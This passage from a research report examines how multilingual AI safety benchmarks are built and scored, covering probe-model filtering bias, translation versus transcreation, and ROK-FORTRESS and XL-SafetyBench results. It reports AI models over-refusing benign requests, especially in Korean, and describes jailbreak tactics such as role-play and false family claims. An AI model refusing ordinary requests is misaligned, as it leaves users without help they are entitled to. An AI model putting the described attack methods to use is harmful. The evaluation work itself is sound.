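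Suppose a team writes 100 prompts that try to get the library assistant to reveal someone else's loans. In 50, the user asks the assistant to play a gossipy librarian, and in the other 50, the user claims to be a relative. The team tries them all on a probe model and keeps the 30 that succeed, which are 25 role-play prompts and five family claims. It then tests two systems. System A is vulnerable to role-play, like the probe, while System B usually resists role-play but tends to reveal loans to users who claim to be relatives.

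| System | Unsafe answers to all 100 prompts | Unsafe answers to the 30 kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (30%) | 24 (80%) |
| B | 40 (40%) | 8 (27%) |

On the full set A is safer than B. On the filtered set A looks three times as dangerous, although neither system has changed.

The size of the shift depends on how far a system's failures coincide with the probe's. If *p* is the share of all prompts that beat the probe, then

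ASR on the kept prompts = ASR on all prompts + (share of prompts that beat both − ASR on all prompts × *p*) / *p*

Of the 100 prompts, 24 succeed against both A and the probe, so the second term for A is (0.24 − 0.30 × 0.30) / 0.30 = 0.50, and its ASR rises from 30% to 80%. For B, 8 prompts succeed against both, so the term is (0.08 − 0.40 × 0.30) / 0.30, or about −0.13, and the ASR falls from 40% to 27%. The filter leaves a system's ASR unchanged only if the system's failures are unrelated to the probe's.

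Real models seem to share weaknesses in this way. Mazeika and colleagues ran four attack methods on six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the attack success rate was very similar within a family but varied widely between families. In a smaller study for MLCommons, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the company PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one AI system were often less effective on others. Neither study filtered a dataset with a probe and measured how the rankings changed, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

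The African benchmark is exposed to this bias because it used few target models. Zindi listed six for the 18 languages, most of them small. It listed only N-ATLaS for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, which together make up 45% of the tests, and only one model for Swahili, which makes up another 33%. Entrants could try other models, but if they mostly followed the list, two models were used to filter more than three-quarters of the benchmark. The Swahili model is a version of Google's Gemma, so other systems built on Gemma may look worse on these prompts than they would on an unfiltered set. A large commercial model might refuse most prompts that beat the 0.4-billion-parameter model listed for Zulu, but still be vulnerable to attacks that entrants didn't need to try on such a weak model.

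For eight of the languages, the only models listed are AfroLM and the Akan model ABENA, which fill in missing words in a text and do not hold conversations. Yet Akan accounts for 3.2% of the benchmark, or about 135 tests. The Akan attacks may have come from runs on other models, and anyone who uses them should first check that they work on a system that can answer.

SoSBench has a related bias, because its builders used three small models as probes to decide which terms to keep. Using several probes makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one. It helps more if the probes differ in origin and size, and if the team keeps a random sample of the prompts that no probe failed on. If builders also publish which probes failed on each prompt, users can check whether a ranking depends on the filter. The probes should not appear in the ranking, because the filter selected prompts they fail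 on.

AILuminate doesn't require suppliers' prompts to beat a particular model, which avoids this bias. But a well-protected system will refuse most of the prompts, so the benchmark needs a great many to measure the few failures.

### Duplicates and balance

A dataset can also look larger than it is, because builders can multiply a short list of prompts by combining each one with many attack techniques or by changing a few words at a time. C-SafeQA, for instance, has 8,877 disguised prompts, all derived from 538 originals, with about 16.5 versions of each. These versions are useful for comparing disguises but less useful as evidence about the range of harmful requests, because a model that lacks information about a subject will probably fail to give harmful help however the request is disguised.

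Statisticians correct for this by estimating an effective sample size. If each original has *m* versions, and the results for two versions of the same original correlate at *r*, then *n* prompts carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) unrelated ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 8,877 disguised prompts would be equivalent to about 1,570 unrelated ones. Builders should therefore report the number of originals alongside the total.

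Removing duplicates takes judgement. Software that compares meanings may treat two prompts as duplicates when they differ only in the ethnic group they name, though in one country that difference might turn an insult into incitement. The software also tends to be less accurate in languages with little digital text. It may miss duplicates in Wolof that it would catch in Swahili, or delete prompts that a Wolof speaker would consider different. A native speaker could review only the borderline pairs, which would be far less work than reading the whole dataset.

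People who choose their own topics cover some more than others. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks in Anthropic's dataset by topic, discrimination and hate speech were the most common, while child abuse and self-harm were much rarer. The African benchmark is most uneven across languages. Swahili has about 1,400 tests, while ten of the 18 languages and the mixed-language prompts together make up the last 5%, or about 210 tests, so those ten languages average at most about 21 tests each.

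Results for languages with few tests are very imprecise. If a system fails half the tests, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for Swahili, 8 for Akan and 21 for a language with 21 tests. A single score for the whole benchmark would mostly reflect results in Swahili and Hausa, so testers should report each language separately, or weight the languages equally in an average and accept a wider margin of error.

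AILuminate avoids such gaps by giving every hazard 1,000 prompts. If a system gives unsafe answers to 1% of a hazard's prompts, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.6 percentage points. But the overall grade pools all the answers, so equal numbers also give every hazard equal weight, and tax advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a nerve agent.

### Writing the benign counterparts

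If harmless prompts are added after the adversarial ones have been collected, perhaps from an existing set such as XSTest, the two groups will differ in more than intent. If the adversarial prompts are long and tell a story while the harmless ones are short questions, a filter could separate them by length alone. It would seem to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it would also block long, innocent stories from real users.

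Writing the harmful and harmless prompts together avoids this. For example, someone who writes a prompt in which a man pretends to be a library user's brother to see her loans can also write one in which a real brother asks how to collect a book she has reserved. The setting, tone and length stay the same, but the model should help only with the second request. FORTRESS, an expert-written dataset on risks to national security and public safety, uses such pairs. The writer knows best which detail makes the first prompt harmful, and that knowledge is hard to recover once a contest has closed or a supplier has delivered its files.

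Builders often already have good material for benign counterparts. HarmBench removed dual-intent requests from its list, but many people make these requests for legitimate reasons, and a system that refuses them is probably too strict. Rejected contest entries could also be used if reviewers recorded why they rejected them, since entries that failed because the request was harmless are candidates for the benign set, but not entries that failed because the model refused.

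Neither AILuminate nor the African benchmark was built from such pairs. Both of AILuminate's personas are malicious or vulnerable users, although Toloka says it also wrote prompts for ordinary users with safe intentions. MLCommons forbids developers to tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, which discourages over-refusal but does not measure it. The African contest asked entrants for an English version of each prompt but not a harmless counterpart, so its benchmark cannot measure over-refusal either.

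## Translating, adapting or writing in the language

Most of the collections described so far began in English. A team that wants to test a model in Hindi or Korean can translate the English prompts, rewrite them for another country (transcreation), or ask speakers of the language to write new ones. Translation makes results easy to compare because the request is the same in every language, but the request may concern institutions that the speakers never deal with. Prompts written from scratch fit the speakers' lives better but have no counterpart in English. All three methods require new work for each language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

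### One prompt by three routes

An example of a harmless English prompt is "My kid brother has his SAT on Saturday and he's a bundle of nerves. Can you give me something to tell him?"

A translator working into Hindi keeps the request, the exam and the day. Word for word, "bundle of nerves" would come out as something like *nason ka gatthar*, a bundle of veins, which nobody says of an anxious boy, so a good translator writes that the brother is very nervous. Hindi also has three words for "you", so the translator must decide whether the user addresses the assistant as a friend or a stranger, which the English leaves open. A professional will probably write in Devanagari, but many people type Hindi in Roman letters and mix in English words. Even a flawless translation may therefore test a tidier Hindi than the model will receive in use, and it still refers to an American exam.

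Someone transcreating the prompt could replace the SAT with the JEE, the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, and write it as a student might type it: "Bhai ka JEE hai Saturday ko, full tension mein hai. Kya bolun usko?" This keeps the intent and makes the exam, script and register fit the user. But the results are harder to compare with those for the English prompt, because worse advice could mean that the model handles mixed Hindi badly or just that it knows less about the JEE.

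A Hindi speaker given only the topic of exam stress might write, "Result aa gaya, 71%. Mausi ka phone aane wala hai, kya bolun?" (The results are out, 71%, and my mother's sister is about to ring. What do I say?) No translator would have written this from the English prompt. To check whether the model does better in English, a tester would have to translate the message, losing the single Hindi word for a mother's sister and much of what her phone call implies.

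Researchers who test general ability have met the same problems. EPFL's *Beyond translation* calls the unnatural phrasing of translated tests "translationese" and presents INCLUDE, a set of more than 197,000 exam questions written natively in 44 languages. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* warns that literal translation can change how difficult a task is or even what it tests. The suite's builders therefore chose translation with expert review, direct writing in Korean, or a mixture for each part.

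### Translated sets: MultiJail and XSafety

MultiJail, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, consists of 315 prompts in ten languages, or 3,150 in all. Most of the English originals come from the crowdworkers' attacks that Anthropic released, so the habits of those American workers reached Javanese and Swahili too. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, follow its grouping of the languages:

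- high-resource: English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese
- medium-resource: Arabic, Korean and Thai
- low-resource: Bengali, Swahili and Javanese

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate MultiJail and other native speakers check a sample, although *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as machine-translated. Deng and colleagues also distinguished an unintentional situation, in which a user asks in their own language and happens to get a harmful answer, from an intentional one, in which an attacker adds instructions meant to break the safeguards. The threefold difference in harmful output between low-resource and high-resource languages, mentioned earlier, comes from the unintentional situation.

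Researchers still use MultiJail, and in recent results a single language raised the average considerably. Qin and colleagues report that Qwen-3-8B, an open model, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 21.68% across the ten languages. The rate was 94.92% in Swahili and 22.22% in Bengali, the next highest. Without Swahili, the average would be about 13.5%. Eight existing training methods left the Swahili rate between 94% and 97%. The model may have almost no safeguards in Swahili, or it may understand the language so poorly that its answers make little sense and the judge still marks them unsafe.

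XSafety is larger, with 28,000 prompts, or 2,800 in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. Wang, Tu and colleagues published it in 2024. They machine-translated existing safety tests covering 14 kinds of problem and had people proofread the translations. They found that models gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. Ning and colleagues single out Bengali as an example of models' poor results on XSafety.

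These results showed that safeguards developed mainly in English can fail when the same request is made in another language. Translated sets are good for testing this because the request stays the same, but they can't show whether a model handles harms the original writers never thought of.

### Local harms and native writing

The Aya red-teaming set, from 2024, tries to cover both global and local harms. Speakers of eight languages (English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino) wrote harmful prompts and labelled each one "global" or "local". A global harm is one that people almost anywhere would recognise, such as a request for help forging a doctor's note. A local harm, such as an insult based on a village nickname, takes knowledge of a particular culture or history to recognise. Testers can compare languages on the global prompts and examine the local ones separately.

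Labelling the prompts is hard for the writers, who know their own culture but have to guess what outsiders would understand. Ning and colleagues say the set is small, at about 8,000 prompts, because people wrote it by hand. It came from the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, so it is third-party only when someone uses it to test another company's system.

LinguaSafe combines translated, transcreated and native material in 45,000 entries. Its 12 languages are English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese, Czech, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian, Serbian, Malay and Bengali. To adapt English prompts, the team used a procedure of translating, estimating and refining:

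1. Google Translate or a language model produces a first version.
2. A language model estimates how good that version is. Besides accuracy, it considers whether the harmful intent has survived and whether the prompt suits the local setting.
3. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a language model rewrites the prompt.
4. People review all the results, including those that passed the second step, and correct them further.

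Ning and colleagues measured errors in a random sample of 500 Bengali and Malay prompts. A language model's plain translations had errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. After the whole procedure, human inspectors found errors in 12% and 3%. This is some of the most direct evidence that checking improves a multilingual dataset, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the people and how much from the software. To find out, the team would have needed error rates from just before the human review, or from people correcting the plain translations directly.

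The remaining errors are four times as common in the Bengali prompts as in the Malay ones, so a difference between a model's scores in the two languages could come partly from those errors.

The team collected native material from posts on forums and social media, and worked with native speakers to find more. It then used two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, to pick out the harmful content. Such a filter tends to keep what the classifiers already recognise. It may drop a post containing a Serbian slur that neither classifier recognises, although finding such posts is a main reason for collecting native data.

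Mixing sources also makes the results harder to interpret. On LinguaSafe's vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.93 in Thai, 13.95 in English and 28.27 in Hungarian. Ning and colleagues class both Thai and Hungarian as medium-resource, so the amount of text available does not explain the difference between them. The model may be less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian entries may be harder. Separate scores for the entries adapted from English would help settle this, because those entries share the same originals.

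For *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a small team of native speakers wrote 5,717 prompts in Kazakh and then translated them into English, the reverse of the usual order. The writers imitated children and teenagers typing into a chat assistant. The prompts average six words, and some mix in Russian, as young people in Kazakhstan do. The categories include academic pressure and family life as well as familiar ones such as violence and self-harm. The writers used ChatGPT and Claude to generate subtopics and some phrasings, and reviewed and reworked every suggestion.

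The dataset captures a register that adult English prompts miss, but many of its prompts are not adversarial. One asks whether it is normal to feel dizzy when standing up, and another asks what extremism is. This makes the test of GPT-4o hard to interpret. The model refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001 prompts, and only 8.8% of those about racism, which Zaghouani and colleagues read as a sign of weak safeguards. But their published example from that category asks whether it is racist to tell someone to go back to their country, a question that a good model would answer.

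The scoring is also a problem, because a keyword detector counted safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals. Many of the responses behind the 50.5% refusal rate for health may therefore have been sensible advice. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses in the detector. They also conclude that the results reveal gaps that English-only testing misses, but they did not run the English translations, so nobody can tell whether GPT-4o would have done better in English. Many of the prompts would make good benign counterparts if someone labelled which ones a model should answer.

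### Do local names expose new failures?

Native writers are scarce, so some teams use software to adapt prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* introduces MSafeTemp, which Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag of ETH Zurich built with language models. The pipeline first blanks out the words that make a prompt harmful. "How can I get hold of my neighbour's library record?" might become "How can I get hold of [private record]?" A model can translate this template without refusing, because nothing harmful is left in it. The pipeline then fills the blank in three ways: with another generic harmful phrase, with something harmless such as the user's own record, or with a real local person, group or institution. The local names come from a "cultural card" that a model writes for each language.

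This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts, mostly for training. A separate test set has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, all derived from 200 HarmBench behaviours. Each behaviour has more than 1,000 versions on average, so the test set, like C-SafeQA, covers far fewer distinct requests than its size suggests.

Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages made 600 judgements on a sample of the prompts. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. Some refusals counted as needless may therefore have been reasonable, so this dataset's over-refusal rates, including those given earlier for Olmo and Llama in Czech and Amharic, are probably too high.

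Translation alone changed the attack success rate, in different directions for different models. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English prompts, but its attack success rate on the translated ones was 13.7%. Llama's rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. The ETH team also claims that localised prompts reveal failures that don't appear with translated ones.

On the HarmBench set, localised prompts had a significantly lower ASR than generic translated prompts on five of the seven main models, and a higher one only on the smaller of two Apertus models. Because the localised prompts often differed in wording as well as in names, the team ran a second test in 12 languages that kept the rest of the wording fixed except for grammatical agreement. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of the prompts with generic phrases and 13.1% of those with local names. For Olmo, the figures were 14.0%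 and 13.3%.

The claim rests on which requests succeeded with local names and which with generic phrases. The researchers measured the overlap by dividing the number of requests that succeeded in both versions by the number that succeeded in at least one. The overlap was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. Of the requests that succeeded in only one version, about 45% succeeded with the local names. At an overlap of 0.45, out of every 100 requests that succeeded in at least one version, 45 succeeded in both, about 25 only with local names and about 30 only with generic phrases.

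So local names revealed failures that those particular translated prompts missed, but the translated prompts revealed slightly more that the local names missed. Any change of wording might uncover new failures, and swapping one generic phrase for another does. In another of the team's tests, 14.4% of templates produced an unsafe answer from Apertus-70B with the first generic phrase, and 25.8% did so with at least one of up to five generic phrases. To show that local knowledge makes a difference, the team would have to show that the failures found by two sets of generic phrases overlap more than those found by generic phrases and local names. Without that comparison, its claim that translation alone cannot reach these failures goes too far.

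### Language and setting in ROK-FORTRESS

Translating a prompt changes only its language, while transcreating it also changes the setting. If a model responds differently to a transcreated prompt, a tester cannot tell which change was responsible. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by testing every combination of language and setting. Its prompts concern national security and public safety, and appear in English or Korean, with American or South Korean people, places and institutions. The team comes from Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

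The dataset has 1,235 tasks, written as 3,810 adversarial prompts. The setting makes no difference for 565 of the tasks, so each has only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 name particular places or institutions and have four versions each. The tasks cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (389), criminal and financial activity (382), political violence and terrorism (370), and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information (94).

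#### How the prompts changed

Lee and colleagues took 739 tasks from the English dataset FORTRESS, and in-house red-teamers wrote 496 new ones. Native Korean speakers with experience of translation and cultural adaptation then translated and adapted the tasks. For a task tied to a place, they identified the names that needed to change, translated the prompt, replaced the American names with comparable Korean ones, and translated the result back into English as a check. For example, they replaced Groom Lake, an American military test site, with the Anheung Test Site and changed the rubric to match. Reviewers checked that the Korean was fluent, that the prompt kept its original intent, and that the substitutions were equivalent. The team did not allow contributors to use AI tools.

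This is careful work, but it includes no comparison with a machine-made version, so it does not show how much the native speakers improved the results.

#### The risk score and the three effects

Each task has its own rubric of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer. Every question carries a weight from 1 to 3 for the seriousness of the detail. A refusal scores 0. For any other answer,

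risk = 100 × (total weight of the harmful details present) / (total weight of all the details in the rubric)

If the weights are 1, 2 and 3, for example, and the answer contains only the detail with weight 3, its risk is 50. A model's score for each version of the prompts is the average risk of its answers over all the tasks. Unlike an ASR, this score reflects degrees of harm.

Suppose a model has the following invented scores:

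| Setting | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 28 |
| South Korea | 34 | 27 |

The language effect is the English score minus the Korean score in the same setting. A positive number means the answers are less harmful in Korean. The effect is 12 points in the American setting (40 − 28) and 7 in the South Korean one (34 − 27).

The setting effect is the score with American names minus the score with South Korean names in the same language. Here it is 6 points in English and 1 in Korean, which averages 3.5.

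The interaction is the language effect in the American setting minus the language effect in the South Korean setting, or 12 − 7 = 5 points. If the two effects simply added up, the score for Korean with South Korean names would be 40 − 12 − 6 = 22. The actual score is 27, because the Korean language lowers the score by less in the South Korean setting. A translation-only test would cover only the first row of the table, so it couldn't measure this interaction.

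Lee and colleagues define the setting effect in two ways. Their formula averages over both languages, but they describe a comparison in English only when reporting their results. In the invented example, these definitions give 3.5 and 6 points, so the published setting effect is best treated as approximate.

#### The judges

Three language models, HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2, judged the answers by majority vote. Lee and colleagues chose them after comparing 2,024 possible panels with human labels for 1,489 rubric questions. Chance-corrected agreement between the panel and the human labels was 0.736, compared with 0.874 between two human annotators. The panel that did best on the original English prompts did much worse on the Korean ones, so the team picked one that worked reasonably well on all four versions. All three judges are also among the 14 models tested, so they helped grade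 their own answers.

The weights are less certain because they depend on which type of harm each rubric question concerns, and two annotators' agreement on this was only 0.57. But the language effect also appeared when Lee and colleagues ignored the weights and counted any answer with at least one harmful detail. Human labels for 97 tasks showed an effect in the same direction for all five models checked, and it was significant for two of them. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

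#### What Korean wording suppressed

Most models gave less harmful answers in Korean, although Lee and colleagues had expected local prompts to get past safeguards built around Western examples. On tasks without a particular setting, the risk score was lower in Korean for 12 of the 14 models, all except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The language effect averaged about 10 points and reached 28 for Mistral Large 3, while the setting effect averaged about 4. With English wording, all 14 models had lower risk scores when the names were South Korean.

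Lee and colleagues call this drop in the amount of harmful detail in the answers, weighted by seriousness, "suppression". Part of the drop came from refusals, which were about 7 percentage points more common in Korean. But when Lee and colleagues left refusals out, 12 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean. The models also refused more of the benign counterparts in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so the Korean wording did not simply make them better at recognising harm. A Korean user may therefore get less help with ordinary questions too.

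Some of the effect comes from how the team made the prompts. Red-teamers had repeatedly refined the attacks against American models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Wording refined to work in English may be less effective in Korean, even if the translation is excellent. This is a form of the probe-model bias described in the previous section, except that the prompts are tuned to a language rather than a model.

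To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues removed the role-play and other tricks and asked for the same things in one or two plain sentences. The average language effect shrank to about 0.9 points. Behind that average, the models split:

- The five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average.
- The five open models from outside South Korea complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points on average.
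- Two of the four South Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2, complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two hardly changed.

The reversal among the open models is good evidence that the tricks caused much of their apparent safety in Korean. The drop from 10 points to 0.9 is less informative, because the first figure is a difference in risk scores and the second is a difference in compliance rates. Models also complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests on average, so most models' rates had little room to fall.

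Other datasets support the view that the direction depends on the model and the prompts. In a part of MSafeTemp that the ETH team kept out of training, Olmo gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the English template prompts and 12.5% of the Korean ones, while Llama's rate fell slightly, from 11.9% to 10.1%. Lee and colleagues also cite CAGE, a 2026 dataset in which prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations. A language model generated CAGE's prompts, which cover broader kinds of harm, so both studies' findings may hold for their own prompts.

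In an abstract from May 2026, Lee and colleagues wrote that a South Korean setting weakened the language effect in "many models", but they changed this to "a subset" in the later version of the paper. After correction for multiple comparisons, this interaction was significant only for K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points). It was positive for 10 of the 14 models, but that split could easily arise by chance.

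For most of these models, translation alone would have given a fair idea of the language effect. Transcreation was necessary to find the two exceptions, both South Korean models, and to measure the setting effect. The study covers only one pair of languages and one pair of countries, so it is unknown whether the same holds for other languages.

### The languages AILuminate covers

AILuminate shows that a large benchmark can spread slowly to new languages even with an industry consortium behind it. When MLCommons released the English version in December 2024, it promised French, Chinese and Hindi versions for early 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). The French version, which MLCommons says has more than 24,000 prompts, came out on 11 February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). That May, MLCommons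 announced scores for Chinese-language models, but only as a proof of concept (MLCommons, 2025).

By June 2026, English and French were still the only languages with public results. On the benchmark's page, MLCommons listed Chinese among the languages of the safety test but said further down that support for Chinese and Hindi was in development. On another page, it called the Chinese benchmark "limited". Tattle had written some Hindi prompts, but the full Hindi version was more than a year overdue.

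Toloka needed only six weeks to deliver its English prompts and their French translations, so translation is probably not the slowest step. AILuminate also needs software that can judge answers in each language. For the next group of languages, MLCommons is researching Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, among others, and is developing a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. This is harder than simply translating prompts, because the 12 hazard categories change to suit each region and native speakers check the prompts in each language. MLCommons planned a first release of a culturally specific benchmark for researchers in summer 2026.

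Other organisations can reuse existing datasets. Government institutes did this in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which used parts of AILuminate and of AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset.

MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes work with Masakhane, a grassroots organisation for African language research, to find out which languages are ready for a future benchmark. For many African languages, even a good set of prompts would not be enough, because the models being tested and the software that judges their answers do not yet work well enough for AILuminate.

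## Separating refusal from incomprehension

A model that barely understands a language can seldom give useful harmful answers in it, so it may have a low attack success rate (ASR) without being careful. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email and replied that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that Karnataka is known for its silk and sandalwood. The answer contains nothing harmful, so it lowers the ASR just as a refusal would. But the model gave no sign of recognising that the request was harmful, and a successor with better Kannada might comply.

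Evaluators can distinguish refusal from incomprehension by giving irrelevant and incoherent answers their own label. *XL-SafetyBench* does this for adversarial prompts from ten countries, and it also tests whether models detect local taboos.

### Ten countries, ten languages

The benchmark has 550 cases for each of ten country-language pairs, or 5,500 in all. The countries are the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (in Arabic). Its builders work at universities, at South Korea's AI Safety Institute and at companies including AIM Intelligence, BMW and Microsoft. Microsoft develops language models, but none of the 37 models tested is its own.

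For each country, 450 of the cases are adversarial prompts. They fall into five categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate and discrimination, socioeconomic conflict, and political misinformation. Each category has five subcategories that all the countries share, such as cryptocurrency scams, and five local ones. One of South Korea's local subcategories is fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay in place of monthly rent. The numbers for each country work out as follows:

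- 5 categories × (5 shared + 5 local) = 50 subcategories, 25 of them shared and 25 local
- 50 subcategories × 3 queries = 150 queries
- 150 queries × 3 variants = 450 prompts

A query is a blunt harmful request in the local language, and a variant is a disguised version of it. Language models drafted the local subcategories and the queries. An attacking model then rewrote each query until it beat three probe models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash), producing one variant per probe.

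The other 100 cases are everyday requests from users who are about to break a local norm without realising it. The team chose 20 norms per country and kept five scenarios for each. In Türkiye, for example, throwing bread away is disrespectful, so a user might mention putting leftover bread in the bin while asking for help with a long list of chores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and is also one of the models tested.

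Two native speakers per country chose the final subcategories, queries and scenarios. Ten of the 20 annotators were co-authors and ten were freelancers. All had lived in their country for at least 15 years, held a degree and had expertise in a relevant field such as law, linguistics or AI safety. The two annotators for each country worked separately, discarded any candidate that either found invalid, and ranked the rest. They agreed on 92.7% to 98.1% of the yes-or-no questions, but only moderately on how specific an item was to their country.

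The native speakers chose five local subcategories from about seven and three queries from four, so language models had already made most of the selection. The team says two annotators reviewed every final item, but the annotation stages it describes do not include the disguised prompts, which a language model corrected. A Turkish speaker may therefore have approved a query without seeing the three prompts that models received. The team also didn't compare the dataset with a version that no annotator had reviewed, so nobody can measure how much the native speakers improved it.

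### Three rates

A judge model, GPT-5.2, assessed every answer. An answer counts as unsafe if it gives harmful information or even partial, indirect guidance, so this ASR is stricter than one that counts only directly harmful answers. The remaining answers are either proper refusals, which respond to the harmful intent, or neutral-safe answers, which are irrelevant or incoherent. For *N* valid answers to adversarial prompts,

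ASR = 100 × (unsafe answers) / *N*

Neutral-safe rate (NSR) = 100 × (neutral-safe answers) / *N*

Proper refusals = 100 − ASR − NSR

The cultural scenarios have a separate measure:

Cultural sensitivity rate (CSR) = 100 × (relevant answers that point out the cultural problem) / (relevant answers)

The CSR leaves out irrelevant answers, so a model that misunderstood a scenario doesn't lose marks for missing the taboo.

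Suppose two models each answer a country's 450 prompts and both have an ASR of 8%:

| Answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 36 (8%) | 36 (8%) |
| Neutral-safe | 9 (2%) | 270 (60%) |
| Proper refusals | 405 (90%) | 144 (32%) |

The two models have the same ASR, but Model B engaged with only 180 of the prompts and gave unsafe answers to 20% of those, compared with 8% for Model A. The 20% is only a rough guide to how often Model B would give unsafe answers if it understood every prompt, because the prompts it did understand may be simpler or more direct than the rest.

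The team checked the judge in seven countries by asking one annotator in each to label 100 answers to adversarial prompts. The annotators agreed with 82.9% of the judge's labels, and two other judge models also agreed fairly well with human labels. However, the annotators chose only between "safe" and "unsafe", and their instructions counted irrelevant answers as "safe". The check therefore supports the ASR but not the division of safe answers into refusals and neutral-safe ones. The judge's instructions define relevance as recognising and addressing the malicious intent, so the judge might classify a curt "I can't help with that" as neutral-safe.

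### Models and countries compared

The team tested ten international models that were then among the strongest. These are their average results across the ten countries:

| Model | ASR (%), lower is safer | CSR (%), higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
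| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

All ten models had an NSR near zero, so the low ASRs of the two Claude models come from refusals. The measured gap between Claude and the OpenAI and Google models is probably too large, though, because every prompt had already succeeded against an OpenAI or Google probe model. This selection bias can't explain the results for Llama and Mistral, which failed on more than 90% of the prompts, because neither Meta nor Mistral supplied a probe model.

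Differences between countries are smaller:

| Country | Average ASR (%) | Average CSR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.5 | 69.5 |
| Indonesia | 38.7 | 52.9 |
| Türkiye | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| India | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| France | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Germany | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Japan | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Spain | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| South Korea | 52.8 | 59.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 57.0 | 44.1 |

The United States had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR), but only six of the ten models had their lowest or joint lowest ASR there. Grok accounts for much of the American lead, with an ASR of 3.1% in the United States and 48.2% in Spain. Without Grok, the gap between the United States and Indonesia shrinks from 4.2 percentage points to 1.8.

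Each country appears in only one language, so the effects of language and culture can't be separated. The high ASR for the Emirates could come from weak safeguards in Arabic, models' unfamiliarity with Emirati subjects, or more effective prompts, since each country has its own set. General language ability doesn't account for the pattern. On a test of general knowledge, the ten models scored about the same in Turkish (84.5%) and Korean (84.4%), yet their average ASR was almost 14 points higher for South Korea than for Türkiye.

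Separating the two influences requires varying them independently, as Lee and colleagues did. The XL-SafetyBench team tested English versions of only the cultural scenarios, for seven countries other than the United States. The average CSR was 47.5% in both the local language and English, so the lead in American scenarios probably has little to do with the English language. Models may know more about American norms, or the American scenarios may be easier.

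Local subjects also made surprisingly little difference to the ASR, which averaged 45.3% for the local subcategories and 44.2% for the shared ones. The builders point out that the shared queries also mention local banks, apps and laws. Prompt selection may have narrowed the gap too, because every prompt had to beat a probe, whatever its subject.

### Local models with few harmful answers

The team also tested 27 models built mainly for one country's language or a small group of languages, three for each country except the United States. ASR and NSR correlated at −0.81 across these models, so those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones.

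Part of this correlation follows from how the rates are defined. Every answer is unsafe, neutral-safe or a proper refusal, so the three rates add up to 100%. A model with an ASR of 90% can't have an NSR above 10%, however well or badly it understands the prompts. Even if every possible split among the three were equally likely, ASR and NSR would correlate at −0.5. If all the models refused equally often, the correlation would be exactly −1.

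The rates of individual models are better evidence. Seven local models had an ASR below 35%:

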